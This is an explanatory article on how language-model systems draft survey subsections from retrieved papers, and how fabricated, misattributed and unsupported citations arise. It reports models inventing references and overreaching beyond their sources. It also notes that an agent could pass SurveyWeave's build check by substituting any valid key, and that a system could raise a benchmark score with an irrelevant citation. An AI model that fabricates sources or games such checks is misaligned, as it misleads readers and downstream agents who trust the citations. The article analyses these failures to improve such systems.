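# Drafting survey subsections from retrieved papers with language models, and the risk of unsupported or fabricated citations

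## What does drafting a survey subsection from retrieved papers involve?

A survey article reviews the published research on one subject. Its authors usually report no new experiments. They organize and compare what others have found and identify what remains open, with citations throughout so that readers can consult the originals. Researchers use surveys to learn about an unfamiliar field or keep up with their own. Since 2024, a growing number of programs have produced such articles with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these programs draft each subsection separately. They search a collection for papers that fit the subsection, put those papers into the model's prompt, and have the model write several hundred words with citations.

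Researchers need faster ways to write surveys. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four AI-related categories of the online repository arXiv received an average of 580 new papers a week in the first seven months of 2023, and 1,377 a week in the same months of 2026. A human team takes weeks to months to write a survey, which then goes out of date quickly. There are also few surveys relative to the number of research papers they are supposed to cover, as *InteractiveSurvey* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out.

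Asking a model for the whole article in one prompt works badly, partly because the input and output are so long. Wen and colleagues put the average paper at around 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so 200 papers come to about two million. Output length was the tighter limit at first. When Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) built *AutoSurvey*, the leading models accepted more than 100,000 tokens but returned at most 4,000 to 8,000, and a survey runs to tens of thousands. That limit has since loosened. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 model, draft surveys with a target of 15,000 to 22,000 words directly from the titles and abstracts of 300 papers. At 10,000 tokens each, the full texts would have come to about three million tokens.

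A bigger model does not remove the other difficulty, which is the limits of parametric knowledge (what a model has retained from training, as opposed to what is in its prompt). This knowledge stops at the date of the training data, so it lacks the newest papers, which are often the reason for wanting a survey. It is also unreliable on bibliographic detail, so a model citing from memory may produce a reference to a paper that does not exist.

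### Retrieval and embeddings

The usual remedy is retrieval, which means searching a collection of papers for those closest to a query. Here the query is the title and short description of a subsection. Most systems search with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate neural network computes from a text in such a way that texts on similar matters get similar lists. The program computes one for every paper in advance, commonly from the title and abstract, and another for the query. It then treats each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and scores a paper *D* against the query *Q* by the cosine of the angle between them:

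$$\cos\theta = \frac{Q \cdot D}{\|Q\|\,\|D\|}$$

A score near 1 means that the two arrows point in almost the same direction. The program keeps the highest-scoring papers, up to a fixed number. *Intelligent Scientific Literature Explorer using Machine Learning (ISLE)* (2025) explains that this method is useful because it can find a paper that describes the same idea as the query, even if they share no words.

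Closeness of this kind is a rough guide to what a subsection needs. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) used citations to group 1.6 million papers into broad and narrower communities. Among a paper's ten nearest neighbours, 45 to 52 percent belonged to the same broad community, but only 15 to 21 percent belonged to the same narrower one. The pattern held across four embedding models and eight scientific domains, and a larger model of the same family added just three to five percentage points at the narrower level. These figures are not error rates, since a paper from another community can still be useful evidence, but they suggest that a search will often return papers on the right topic that address a different question. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when collecting papers about systems that retrieve images as well as text, because similarity scores tended not to separate these papers clearly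 from the much larger literature on text alone.

### The order of work

Many later systems follow or modify AutoSurvey's method. AutoSurvey starts from a database of 530,000 computer science papers and retrieves the 1,200 closest to the survey's topic. Their combined abstracts are too long for one prompt, so the program splits them at random into batches of 30,000 tokens. The model writes an outline for each batch and merges these into a single outline of eight sections, with a title and a brief description for every subsection.

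The program then searches again, using the description of one subsection as the query, and takes 60 papers. These form the evidence set, meaning the papers, abstracts or notes that the drafting model receives for that subsection. AutoSurvey supplies only the first 1,500 tokens of each paper, about 15 percent of a paper of average length, so a result that appears only in the later pages is missing from the prompt.

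The model drafts the subsections in parallel, which saves time but means that it writes each one without seeing those around it. It is told to cite the supplied papers by title. In the next step, citation linking, the program turns whatever the model wrote as a citation into an entry in the reference list. The model then reviews the citations again with the same papers available and smooths the transitions between subsections. AutoSurvey runs the whole procedure twice and keeps the better survey.

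Other systems, such as InteractiveSurvey, write the text first, then search the papers for passages that resemble each sentence and cite them.

### Three ways a citation can fail

Suppose a program is drafting the subsection on neural networks for a survey of flood forecasting. (Every paper in this example is invented.) The evidence set contains a paper by Okafor and Lind, who trained a network on twelve gauges along a single river. It predicted the water level a day ahead with a fifth less error than the hydrological model then in use. The set also includes a paper by Marsh on rainfall radar, which mentions Okafor and Lind's result in passing in its introduction. A faithful draft might read, "On one river, a neural network reduced the error of day-ahead forecasts by a fifth," with a citation of Okafor and Lind.

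The model might instead cite "Okafor and Petersen, *Deep Networks for Flood Warning*," a plausible-sounding paper that doesn't exist. This is a fabricated reference. The term can also cover references with invented details, but usage varies. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, called a reference fabricated only if they could find no work with a matching or nearly matching title and author. They counted wrong journals or page numbers for real articles separately, as citation errors.

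The draft may also have the correct sentence but cite Marsh. This is a misattributed citation, because the paper is real but isn't the source of the claim. A reader who looks up Marsh will find a remark about someone else's experiment. Wang and colleagues found a similar case in AutoSurvey's output, where the draft cited a paper for the European Union's data protection regulation although that paper only mentions it.

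The last possibility is a sentence such as "Neural networks forecast floods more accurately than hydrological models," with a citation of Okafor and Lind. The paper exists, is on the topic, and is the one the model drew on, but an experiment on one river, one day ahead, cannot establish a statement about floods in general. This is an unsupported claim, probably the hardest of these errors to notice, because the reference is real and the error shows only when a reader compares the sentence with the paper.

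The categories overlap somewhat, because a misattributed citation usually also leaves its claim unsupported. The exception is when the wrong paper happens to repeat the finding, as Marsh's does.

Retrieval helps most against fabricated references. The prompt contains real titles, so the model need not recall any, and the program can check every citation against a list and discard any that isn't on it. Retrieval also helps against misattribution by narrowing the choice to a few dozen papers, but those papers are similar and therefore easy to confuse. It helps least with unsupported claims. Even when Okafor and Lind's abstract is in the prompt, nothing in the procedure limits the sentence to what the abstract supports.

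Retrieval does improve support. When Wang and colleagues switched it off in AutoSurvey, the share of citations that helped to support their sentence fell from 77 to 52 percent, as judged by a language model. Even with retrieval on, the judge found close to a fifth of the citing sentences in the longest surveys unsupported. Wang and colleagues then checked 100 unsupported claims by hand. In 51 the draft had stretched a finding beyond what the paper covered, in 39 the citation was irrelevant or wrongly connected to the claim, and in 10 the draft misrepresented the paper. None could cite an invented paper, because AutoSurvey matches every citation to a real paper in its database. The sample is small and comes from one system, but it fits the flood example and suggests that overreach is the most common fault once references are guaranteed to exist.

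### From copied sentences to agents

Programs were writing about other people's papers before large language models existed. Hoang and Kan (2010), in *Towards Automated Related Work Summarization*, built one for the "related work" section of a research paper, which is like a short survey. A person supplied the papers and a tree of topics. The program selected sentences by their keywords, arranged them according to the tree, and replaced "we" with a citation of the paper each sentence came from. Such a system cannot invent a reference and is unlikely to misattribute one. But Hoang and Kan recognized that a sentence copied without its context could "lead to false inferences," so they let the program include up to two of the sentences that followed it.

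Around 2020, neural networks began to compose the sentences themselves. In *Automatic Related Work Generation*, Li and Ouyang (2022) recount that many early ones could take in so little text that they worked from the abstract of a single paper and wrote one sentence about it. In *Related Work and Citation Text Generation*, Li and Ouyang (2024) report that all the systems they reviewed skipped the search for papers and started from the list that the human author had cited.

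Large language models raised the possibility of writing reviews without supplied papers. Meta trained Galactica on a collection that included 48 million papers. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues argued in *Galactica* (2022) that such a model could write literature reviews and predict citations from its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. They hoped it would eventually replace search engines, but acknowledged that a model may blend facts stored in its weights and saw a strong case for adding retrieval in future work. Meta released a public demo in November 2022 and took it down after three days, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). One complaint, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*, was that Galactica credited real researchers with papers that do not exist.

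ChatGPT came out two weeks later with the same weakness. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had it write 84 short literature reviews without giving it any papers, and found that 55 percent of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18 percent of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Newer models do better but still fabricate references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on orthopaedic guidelines, reports that 195 of 2,736 references, about 7 percent, were fabricated.

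In 2024, AutoSurvey combined the two lines of work by using a search to find real papers and a large language model to write a full-length survey. Wang and colleagues reported that each survey cost $1.20 and took three minutes. AutoSurvey and the similar systems that followed in 2025 shared a weakness: they ran each stage only once. If the search missed an important paper or the outline divided the field badly, the mistake remained in the final text.

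The agent systems of 2025 and 2026 try to fix this. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools and choosing each step based on earlier results. In *DeepSurvey*, by Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), agents read the full papers and take notes, assign papers to sections before any drafting, and check the citations in every paragraph against the assigned papers. SurveyWeave uses one agent for the papers, one for the outline and one for the text, and if a gap turns up during writing, the program can go back to collect more papers or revise the outline. The reading and reviewing costs about $28 and takes nearly two hours per survey. Deep research agents, such as those sold by OpenAI and Google, are similar in that they plan searches, read sources and write a cited report, but they usually draw on dozens of web pages, while a survey may need hundreds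 or thousands of papers.

### Who relies on a survey

People often use a survey as a guide to a field they do not yet know, so they have trouble spotting its mistakes. A later author who is short of time may copy a sentence and its citation from the survey without opening the cited paper, and any error in it then appears in both places. Zhang and colleagues warn that fluent writing can lead readers to trust generated surveys more than they should.

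Some readers of surveys are now AI research agents, which plan and run experiments with little human direction. Yang and colleagues argue that these agents increasingly rely on surveys as a main source of knowledge about a field, and that unsupported claims in surveys can spread into later research. In one test, they gave a coding agent eight hours to improve a neural-network method for solving physical equations, with a survey as its only literature. With the DeepSurvey text, the agent reached a relative error of 0.0153, against 0.0381 for the best published method. This is thin evidence that DeepSurvey's surveys are better than others, because it is the best of three runs and was reported by the system's own developers. The record of the run is more informative, because it shows that the agent based design decisions directly on the survey's explanations. An agent that read in the flood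 survey that neural networks beat hydrological models might likewise build on that claim without repeating the comparison on a second river.

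## How is the model prompted to write a subsection?

Most of these systems give the drafting model one long prompt per subsection. Wang and colleagues published AutoSurvey's prompts in full, so readers can follow the drafting step line by line. Later systems changed which papers go into the prompt, how much of each paper the model sees, whether it can read the rest of the draft, and how much it has to write.

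### AutoSurvey's drafting prompt

After retrieving the 60 papers for a subsection, the program fills in a prompt template. The template begins with the survey's topic and full outline, which shows the model which subjects belong elsewhere. The 60 papers come next, followed by the subsection's name and one-sentence description. The program uses that description both to search for papers and to specify what the model should write.

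In the flood survey, the description might be "Reviews neural networks for predicting river levels and compares them with hydrological models." The model wrote that sentence while planning the section, from a different set of papers, and no step checks that the 60 papers contain such a comparison. If the only comparison in them is Okafor and Lind's test on one river, the model will probably still try to write a general one to match the description.

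The requirements come after the description. The subsection should have "more than" a certain number of words. After any sentence "based on specific papers above," the model should give the title of the paper in square brackets. Four short rules then explain when to cite:

- when summarizing existing literature
- when discussing specific theories, models or data
- when using an established method, in which case the citation should go to its creators
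- when a source backs up a conclusion or argument

The last line repeats the minimum length and asks for the text of the subsection alone.

All four rules concern when a sentence needs a citation, and none limits what the sentence may claim based on the cited paper. For example, "Neural networks forecast floods more accurately than hydrological models," followed by the title of Okafor and Lind's paper, complies with all four.

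The rule about methods can cause a different error, because the paper that introduced a method may not be among the 60 listed papers. The model can then cite a listed paper that only uses the method, which would be a misattribution, or it can recall the original title from memory. The prompt permits titles from memory because it doesn't restrict citations to the list. Wang and colleagues did this on purpose so that the model could draw on its parametric knowledge, and they relied on the later matching of titles to the database to keep invented papers out.

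### Abstracts or full text

At up to 1,500 tokens from each paper, the extracts that Wang and colleagues describe can come to this total for one subsection:

$$60 \times 1{,}500 = 90{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

Claude 3 Haiku, their main drafting model, accepts 200,000 tokens, so the extracts fit easily. Sixty complete papers of 10,000 tokens each would total 600,000 tokens, three times the limit.

But when Zhang and colleagues ran AutoSurvey's released code for their 2026 comparison, they found that the drafting model receives only abstracts. The code includes a function that loads full texts but never calls it.

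It is unclear whether this was also true of the 2024 experiments, but the published token counts suggest that it was not. A survey of 32,000 tokens took about 3 million tokens of input. If an abstract has around 250 tokens, 60 of them come to 15,000. The program sends the papers twice for each subsection, once for drafting and once for checking the citations, so even 40 subsections would use only 1.2 million tokens for papers. With the longer extracts, 16 subsections would use 2.9 million. This estimate is rough because outlining and polishing also use some of the total, but the reported figure is easier to explain if the model read more than abstracts. The released version may differ from the one that Wang and colleagues used.

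The discrepancy affects how to read later comparisons. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AutoSurvey drafted from abstracts. The same is probably true of Yang and colleagues' tests, since they also ran their competitors' official code. A reader who knows only the 2024 paper could easily assume that the model in these tests saw the opening pages of every source.

Yang and colleagues designed DeepSurvey partly to avoid relying on abstracts. Its notes on the full papers cover contributions, methods, experiments, assumptions and limitations. The drafting model receives the notes for the papers assigned to its subsection, together with the outline, the description and an analysis of how related papers compare. A note is much shorter than the paper but can include details from the later pages. For Okafor and Lind, the limitations part would probably record that they tested only one river, which their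 abstract might not mention. But a model also wrote the note, and if it gets a result wrong, a drafting model that is given only the note cannot detect the error.

To measure what the notes contribute, Yang and colleagues replaced them with abstracts and left the rest of DeepSurvey unchanged. Citation recall, the share of claims that their cited papers together support, fell from 63 to 60 percent. Citation precision, the share of individual citations that help support their claims, fell from 57 to 53 percent. Analytical depth, rated by a judge model (a language model that does the scoring), fell more, from 7.9 to 7.2 out of 10.

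Text drafted from abstracts can be well supported by the cited papers. Zhang and colleagues sampled claims from each survey and had a model check them against the full text of the cited papers. SurveyAgent-HKA, which drafts from abstracts, had the highest share of supported claims, at 98.7 percent. SurveyWeave, whose agents can read full papers, had 97.6 percent. AutoSurvey also worked from abstracts but had 93.6 percent, so other features of a system evidently matter too. The scores may be high because a model with only an abstract tends to repeat the paper's main finding, which the full text nearly always supports. Full texts seem to be more useful for detail and comparison than for getting simple statements right.

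### Which papers reach the prompt

AutoSurvey takes the 60 papers whose abstracts are most similar to the description. Similarity is weak evidence that a paper is important or well regarded, and in *SURVEYFORGE*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that AutoSurvey's drafts often left out a field's key papers. Their system, SurveyForge, also gives the model 60 papers per subsection from a database of titles and abstracts, but chooses them differently.

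SurveyForge first has a model split the subsection's description into several narrower queries. To keep these close to the subject, the model sees papers that the program retrieved earlier for the surrounding section. The program then searches only the papers it collected for the whole outline, 1,500 in the published experiments, and sorts the results into groups that each span two years of publication. From each group it keeps the papers with the most citations. The number it keeps from group *g* is

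$$k_g = \frac{|n_g|}{|L|}\,K$$

where $|n_g|$ is the number of papers in the group, $|L|$ is the number in all groups together, and $K$ is the number wanted. Suppose that a search returns 200 papers and the program wants 60. If 100 of them date from 2023–2024, 60 from 2021–2022 and 40 from 2019–2020, it keeps the 30, 18 and 12 most cited papers from those periods. Without the groups, older papers would crowd out new ones, which have had little time to collect citations.

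In a test on ten topics, 40 percent of a survey's references also appeared in human-written surveys of the topic when this step was used, compared with 30 percent without it. The measure favours the method somewhat, because human authors also tend to cite well-known papers. It also doesn't assess whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. A highly cited paper on flood forecasting may suit the subsection but be the wrong source for a particular sentence.

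SurveyForge's prompt is stricter than AutoSurvey's in that it tells the model to cite only the papers provided. This should reduce citations from memory, although the model may not always follow the instruction.

SurveyWeave supplies far fewer papers. One of its agents looks at the titles, abstracts and quality ratings of the 30 highest-ranked candidates for a section and selects between 3 and 10. If fewer than about three papers address the section's subject directly, or if the section is meant to make a comparison that the papers cannot support, the agent looks further down the ranking, as far as the ninetieth paper. If that does not help, the agent in charge of the outline cuts the section, merges it with another, narrows its subject or keeps it short. In the flood survey, this check would ideally flag the planned comparison with hydrological models before it was drafted.

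The choice between 60 papers and 10 is partly about how to use limited space in the prompt. Ten complete papers of average length have about 100,000 tokens, close to the 90,000 in AutoSurvey's 60 extracts. A long list makes it more likely that the prompt includes the right paper, while a short list lets the model see much more of each paper and gives it fewer similar ones to confuse. SurveyWeave can use a short list because an agent has already compared the candidates, whereas AutoSurvey depends on the similarity search.

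DeepSurvey assigns papers to subsections using the notes and an analysis of how the papers relate, while AutoSurvey runs a separate search for each subsection. In AutoSurvey, a paper of broad interest can therefore be retrieved for many subsections, and several may describe it as if for the first time.

*SurveyGen-I* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selects passages rather than whole papers. The program starts with a collection of papers for the entire survey and can run an additional search for a subsection. The paper describes this search as a response to insufficient context, but in practice a model decides whether it is needed while making the writing plan, based on the outline and before the program has looked for passages for that subsection. The program then takes the ten passages from the combined collection that best match the subsection.

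SurveyGen-I then tries to keep the drafting model from citing the wrong paper. In the flood example, suppose that one of the ten passages comes from Marsh's introduction, where Marsh mentions Okafor and Lind's result. A model that sees only this passage is likely to cite Marsh for that result. SurveyGen-I searches each passage for citations of other papers and uses a model to pick out those that point to the original source of an idea or result. It looks up those papers in Semantic Scholar, an online index of research, and adds their abstracts to the prompt, along with notes on where the citations occurred and an instruction to cite the original source. When Chen and colleagues switched this step off, the average number of references per survey fell from 286 to 225. They did not measure whether the step reduced misattributed citations.

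### Drafting in parallel or in sequence

AutoSurvey and SurveyForge both draft all subsections in parallel. Wang and colleagues compared AutoSurvey with a simpler program that kept prompting the model to continue until the survey was long enough. For surveys of 64,000 tokens, AutoSurvey was about six times as fast and its text was better supported, with citation recall of 82 percent, compared with 69 percent for the simpler program. The comparison does not isolate the effect of drafting in parallel, because the simpler program also lacked AutoSurvey's outline and separate searches.

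Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the drawback is repetition. The outline in the prompt does not show whether a neighbouring subsection has already explained how a river gauge works or used a different name for the same method. Both systems then have the model revise the text to reduce such problems.

Parallel drafting also allowed a programming error. Zhang and colleagues found that AutoSurvey's released code shared two lists between subsections when each should have had its own papers and references. SurveyForge's code needed the same two corrections. The researchers do not report how often this caused a visible mistake, but such an error can make a subsection's evidence unreliable however carefully the prompt is worded.

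SurveyGen-I drafts in stages. A model decides which subsections a reader needs before each of the others, and the program calculates a stage number τ for every subsection *s*:

$$\tau(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ has no prerequisites} \\ 1 + \max \tau(s') & \text{over all prerequisites } s' \text{ otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the flood survey, a subsection on river gauges might have no prerequisites and belong to stage 0. The subsection on neural networks depends on it and would belong to stage 1, and a comparison with hydrological models would belong to stage 2. If a subsection on rainfall radar also had no prerequisites, it would be in stage 0 too, and the program could draft it at the same time as the one on gauges.

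After each subsection is written, the program stores its text and technical terms in a memory. Before a later subsection is drafted, a model uses this memory to plan the main points. The drafting model then follows the plan, which may leave out details of the earlier wording. At the end of each stage, a model can also add new subsections, or merge, rename, reorder or delete those not yet written.

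Chen and colleagues report a consistency score of 4.59 out of 5 for SurveyGen-I, compared with 4.00 for AutoSurvey and 4.17 for SurveyForge. The difference deserves little weight because GPT-4o mini both wrote the SurveyGen-I surveys and scored all the surveys, and the SurveyForge surveys were demonstration examples from its project page. Chen and colleagues also tested versions of their system with parts removed, but they never removed only the memory.

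SurveyWeave writes its main sections strictly in order. A model first writes a short trial draft of the survey to find overlaps. For each section, a new instance of the model then receives the writing plan, the selected papers with notes on them, and the finished text of all earlier sections, so it can refer back to an explanation instead of repeating it. SurveyWeave writes the introduction and conclusion last, when the rest of the text is available. An unsupported claim in an early section goes into the prompt for every later section, where the model may treat it as established. Zhang and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

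In the TargetedRAG baseline, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write a whole survey from 300 papers in a single call. The prompt gives each paper's number, title, year, authors and abstract. A hundred of the papers are those most cited by the core literature on the topic, and the other 200 are the closest to the topic description among the rest. The model cites papers by number and has no tools or access to full texts. The surveys averaged 16,624 words.

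This approach is much cheaper. In the same comparison, TargetedRAG cost $0.40 per survey, compared with $4.39 for AutoSurvey using the same drafting model. TargetedRAG sent 300 abstracts once. AutoSurvey had seven sections of three or four subsections, so it needed 21 to 28 drafting prompts. With 60 abstracts in each prompt, it sent 1,260 to 1,680 abstracts, many of them repeatedly, and then sent them again to check the citations.

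TargetedRAG also had a slightly higher share of supported claims than AutoSurvey, 95.8 percent against 93.6. This may be partly because its papers came from SurveyWeave's more careful collection process, while AutoSurvey ran its own search. The result shows that a 2026 model can write a long survey from abstracts at least as accurately as AutoSurvey, though not that a single call is better. The old limit on output length is therefore no longer a sufficient reason to draft each subsection separately.

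### How much text to ask for

The table summarizes what the drafting model receives in each system and the length it should produce.

| System | Papers supplied | What the model sees | Order of drafting | Length requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey | 60 closest to the subsection's description | Up to 1,500 tokens of each, according to the paper; abstracts only in the released code | All subsections in parallel | More than a set number of words per subsection |
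| SurveyForge | 60 per subsection, favouring the most cited in each two-year group | Abstracts | All subsections in parallel | More than a set number of words per subsection |
| SurveyGen-I | Sources of the ten best passages, plus papers they cite | Passages from full texts, abstracts of the cited papers, and a plan based on earlier text | In stages, with parallel drafting inside each stage | 3–4 paragraphs, about 300–600 words per subsection |
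| DeepSurvey | Papers assigned before drafting | Notes on the full texts and comparisons between papers | Subsections, then the sections that contain them | No figure in the paper's main text |
| SurveyWeave | 3–10 selected per section | Papers, notes and all finished earlier sections | Main sections in order | 15,000–22,000 words for the whole survey |
| TargetedRAG | 300 for the whole survey | Numbered abstracts | One call | 15,000–22,000 words for the whole survey |

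Earlier designs often set a minimum length. SurveyForge words this requirement more firmly than AutoSurvey, stating that the text "must be more than" the given number of words, and repeats it at the end of the prompt. SurveyAgent-HKA originally asked for at least 300 words per subsection. These minimums were probably set because the models available at the time produced short output. Wang and colleagues also classified finished surveys by their minimum length, so anything from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens counted as an 8,000-token survey.

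Zhang and colleagues changed the length instruction in AutoSurvey's prompt from "more than 500 words" to "about 500 words" so that its surveys would be similar in length to the others. For the same reason, they changed SurveyAgent-HKA's minimum to a range of 300 to 500 words. A 900-word draft meets AutoSurvey's original minimum, but a 350-word draft does not, even if it covers everything useful in the papers. "About 500 words" discourages drafts that are much longer or shorter.

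Changing the wording did not give Zhang and colleagues precise control over length. If AutoSurvey kept to its seven sections of three or four subsections, at about 500 words per subsection, its surveys would have 10,500 to 14,000 words, but they averaged 17,562. SurveyForge, whose prompt they left unchanged, averaged 24,028 words, although they had set its subsection lengths to total about 18,500. Three other systems were given a range of 15,000 to 22,000 words for the whole survey. TargetedRAG and SurveyWeave averaged within that range, while Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, averaged only 12,853. SurveyForge's long surveys are consistent with minimums leading to longer text, but Zhang and colleagues did not try both wordings on the same system, so the size of the effect is unknown.

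A minimum length causes the most trouble when the search finds little. If Okafor and Lind's experiment is all there is to report, a faithful subsection on neural networks might take 100 words. To reach 500, the model has to add background from memory, bring in loosely related papers, or draw broader conclusions from the one experiment. The instruction doesn't allow the model to stop early, though how much this increases the number of unsupported claims is a separate question. SurveyWeave avoids the conflict by letting the model keep a section short when there is little to report.

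Some prompts also require content that the papers may not provide. SurveyForge instructs the model to compare approaches, offer "novel insights," and end with future directions in every subsection. An abstract may not provide a basis for any of these, so the model may have to supply some of the material itself, even though it is also instructed to support its key claims with citations.

Requests for many citations can have a similar effect. SurveyForge instructs the model to cite as many relevant papers as possible. SurveyGen-I requires at least four citations in every paragraph and recommends six or more where the material allows. Three or four paragraphs therefore need at least 12 to 16 citations, drawn from ten passages and the abstracts of the papers those passages cite. The prompt instructs the model not to invent citations to meet the quota, and to rephrase or omit unsupported claims.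 It also allows connecting sentences without citations, but ends by requiring a citation for every sentence. Chen and colleagues report an average of 281 references per survey, compared with 73 for AutoSurvey, as evidence of better use of the literature. Their measures of reference quality cover the number, density and age of the references, so a paper unrelated to its sentence improves the score as much as one that supports it.

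TargetedRAG's prompt sets no citation quota. It tells the model that it need not cite every record but should cite those that support what it writes.

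## How does a citation in the draft become an entry in the reference list?

A drafting model leaves markers in its text where the citations belong. A marker might be a paper's title in brackets, a number or a short code. Citation linking turns each marker into a numbered citation and adds the paper's authors, title and year to the reference list. This step largely determines whether an invented paper can appear in the finished survey.

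In most systems, the program creates the reference entry from the citation marker alone, not the sentence around it. It can therefore ensure that the marker leads to a real paper, but it cannot check whether that paper supports the sentence.

### Matching titles to the nearest paper

AutoSurvey's prompt has the model write titles in square brackets, and Wang and colleagues use each bracketed title as a search query. The program computes an embedding of the title and compares it with the titles in the database. If *m* is the title that the model wrote and *D* is the database, the paper that goes into the reference list is

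$$L(m) = \arg\max_{d \in D} \cos\bigl(e(m), e(d)\bigr)$$

where *e* turns a title into its embedding and "arg max" picks the paper *d* with the highest cosine.

Embeddings can match a title even when the model has shortened it or got a word wrong, whereas a letter-by-letter comparison would fail. The matching also helps Wang and colleagues let the model cite from memory while keeping invented papers out. If the model cites a paper from memory that the search for this subsection missed, the program will probably find it, as long as it is in the database.

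The formula always returns a paper, even when the closest title in the database is a poor match. Wang and colleagues mention no minimum score below which the program drops the citation.

In the flood survey, the model might write the correct sentence, "On one river, a neural network reduced the error of day-ahead forecasts by a fifth," and follow it with the title *Deep Networks for Flood Warning*. No such paper exists. Suppose the database contains the three papers below (the papers and the scores are made up):

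| Title in the database | Subject | Cosine with the invented title |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Networks for Flood Mapping from Satellite Images* | Outlining flooded areas after the event | 0.88 |
| *Flood Warnings and Public Response* | How residents react to warnings | 0.79 |
| *Predicting River Levels a Day Ahead at Twelve Gauges* | Okafor and Lind's experiment, the real source | 0.71 |

The program picks the satellite paper, and its real authors, title and year go into the reference list, so the fabricated reference becomes a misattributed citation. This is arguably worse for the reader. A search for the invented title would have found nothing and exposed the problem in a minute. A search now finds the satellite paper, and someone has to open it to discover that it contains no forecasts.

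A minimum score would be of limited help because it could also reject correct matches. If the model had shortened Okafor and Lind's title to "River Level Prediction," the correct match might have scored 0.82. A cutoff high enough to reject the satellite paper, at 0.88, would have rejected this match too.

The program can also make a correct citation wrong, because AutoSurvey's database contains only arXiv papers. For *SurGE*, a benchmark for generated surveys, Su, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched arXiv for the papers cited in 205 human-written computer science surveys. About 30 percent of the references were unavailable, mostly because they had appeared in closed-access journals or other restricted venues. If a model correctly remembers one of those papers, AutoSurvey's program will replace it with the arXiv paper whose title is closest.

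Dates can cause the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues reran AutoSurvey in 2026, they replaced its database with their own collection of about 294,000 papers from 2023 onward. If the model cited an older paper from memory, the citation would have been changed to a newer paper.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the program had treated bracketed mathematics as titles. For example, a sentence in the flood survey might explain that the network scales each reading to the range [0, 1]. The program would take "0, 1" as a title, find the nearest paper and replace the range with a citation, which would make the sentence meaningless and add an irrelevant paper to the reference list. Zhang and colleagues restored the mathematics before scoring the surveys, and changed SurveyForge's code so that it would leave such notation unchanged. Anyone who runs the released versions without these repairs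 may get worse citations than those in the published comparison.

The shared-list error in the same code is also hard to spot from the reference list, because if one subsection picks up another's references, every entry is still a real paper, probably on a related subject.

When AutoSurvey later reviews the citations, the model can correct or remove any that do not support their sentences. But the titles most likely to be wrong are those from outside the 60 supplied papers, and the model has no text to check them against.

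It is unclear how often the matching goes wrong, because Wang and colleagues checked unsupported claims by hand but did not separate the model's mistakes from the program's. In the 2026 rerun, however, a judge model rated 98.5 percent of the citations in AutoSurvey's surveys as contributing to their sentences, compared with 99.0 percent for TargetedRAG, which does not match titles. I would not read much into half a point, but such a small gap suggests that bad matches are now rare, probably because a current model mostly copies titles from its prompt.

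### Citing numbers from a closed list

TargetedRAG avoids the guesswork by numbering its 300 papers. The prompt includes an instruction to cite only these papers, and the model cites one by writing a citation command containing its number. Ordinary code then looks up the number and prints the stored title and authors. The model writes no bibliographic details, so it cannot get them wrong. If it uses a number outside the list, such as 312, the code finds no record to print.

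The weakness of citing papers by number is that errors are hard to notice. A title with one wrong word is still recognizable, but a model that writes 74 instead of 47 has cited a different paper. Nothing in the draft reveals the mistake, because both papers are real and concern the survey's topic. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

A model given a closed list also can't cite a paper that the search missed. It has to leave the statement uncited, drop it or misattribute it to a listed paper. AutoSurvey's prompt carries the same risk of misattribution, but it lets the model name the right paper, which can then be cited if the database contains it.

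A benchmark's scoring rules can hide this drawback. Su and colleagues count any citation of a paper outside their collection as a hallucination and give it zero for its fit with the survey, the section and the sentence. A correct reference to a closed-access journal article therefore scores the same as an invented one. AutoSurvey could raise its score by replacing that correct reference with an irrelevant paper from the collection, which gets half a point for the sentence if the scoring model finds that its abstract neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

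### Citing keys that the build can reject

SurveyWeave uses the citation method of LaTeX, the typesetting system common in the sciences. Each paper in a bibliography file has a short key, such as "okafor2024." The writer puts the key in the text, and the software finds the record and prints the reference. If LaTeX cannot find a key, it normally prints a question mark and continues. SurveyWeave's build tool, which turns the source text into a PDF, instead rejects any key that does not belong to a paper in the survey's collection.

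An invented paper therefore causes a visible failure. If the model cites "petersen2023" and the collection has no such paper, the agent has to resolve the error before it can get a finished document. It may find a proper source or remove the claim. It could also substitute any valid key, and the build would succeed whether or not that paper supports the claim.

The tool checks citation keys against the whole collection, which is much larger than the set of papers used for any one section. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the collection averaged 1,187 papers on the topic and 395 background papers. The model could therefore cite a paper from outside a section's set without having read it, and the key would still pass the check.

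The large collection does reduce the risk that an important paper is missing from the list, though. To find background papers, the program follows the references of the papers on the topic and can recover up to 250 frequently cited works that the database lacks, so older papers can be included. SurveyWeave can also retrieve more papers later, so its list is closed at any given moment but can grow.

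The printed details come from stored records here too. Agents may correct an entry's authors, title, venue and year. This helps when a record is out of date, but it also creates a small risk that the model will introduce errors into a real reference.

Keys and numbers also give the program a record of exactly which paper each citation refers to. When Zhang and colleagues scored the surveys, their evaluation software could use that record to fetch the paper. For other surveys, it had to search public indexes for the title or identifier given in the reference list.

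### References that the model writes itself

Chatbots and many deep research agents write out the reference or web address themselves. These references aren't linked to a stored record, so only the model's accuracy and any later check guard against citing a source that doesn't exist.

Codex, the general coding agent in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, searched the open web, chose its own literature and wrote its own bibliography, under instructions not to fabricate papers or their details. The researchers accepted a survey only if every citation in the text led to an entry in its bibliography. This check catches a citation to entry 14 when the list has only 13 entries, but it would miss an invented paper listed as entry 14. The evaluation software then looked for each entry in scholarly indexes and classified it as found, existing but unobtainable, or not found. A "not found" result doesn't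 prove that a paper was fabricated, since indexes have gaps.

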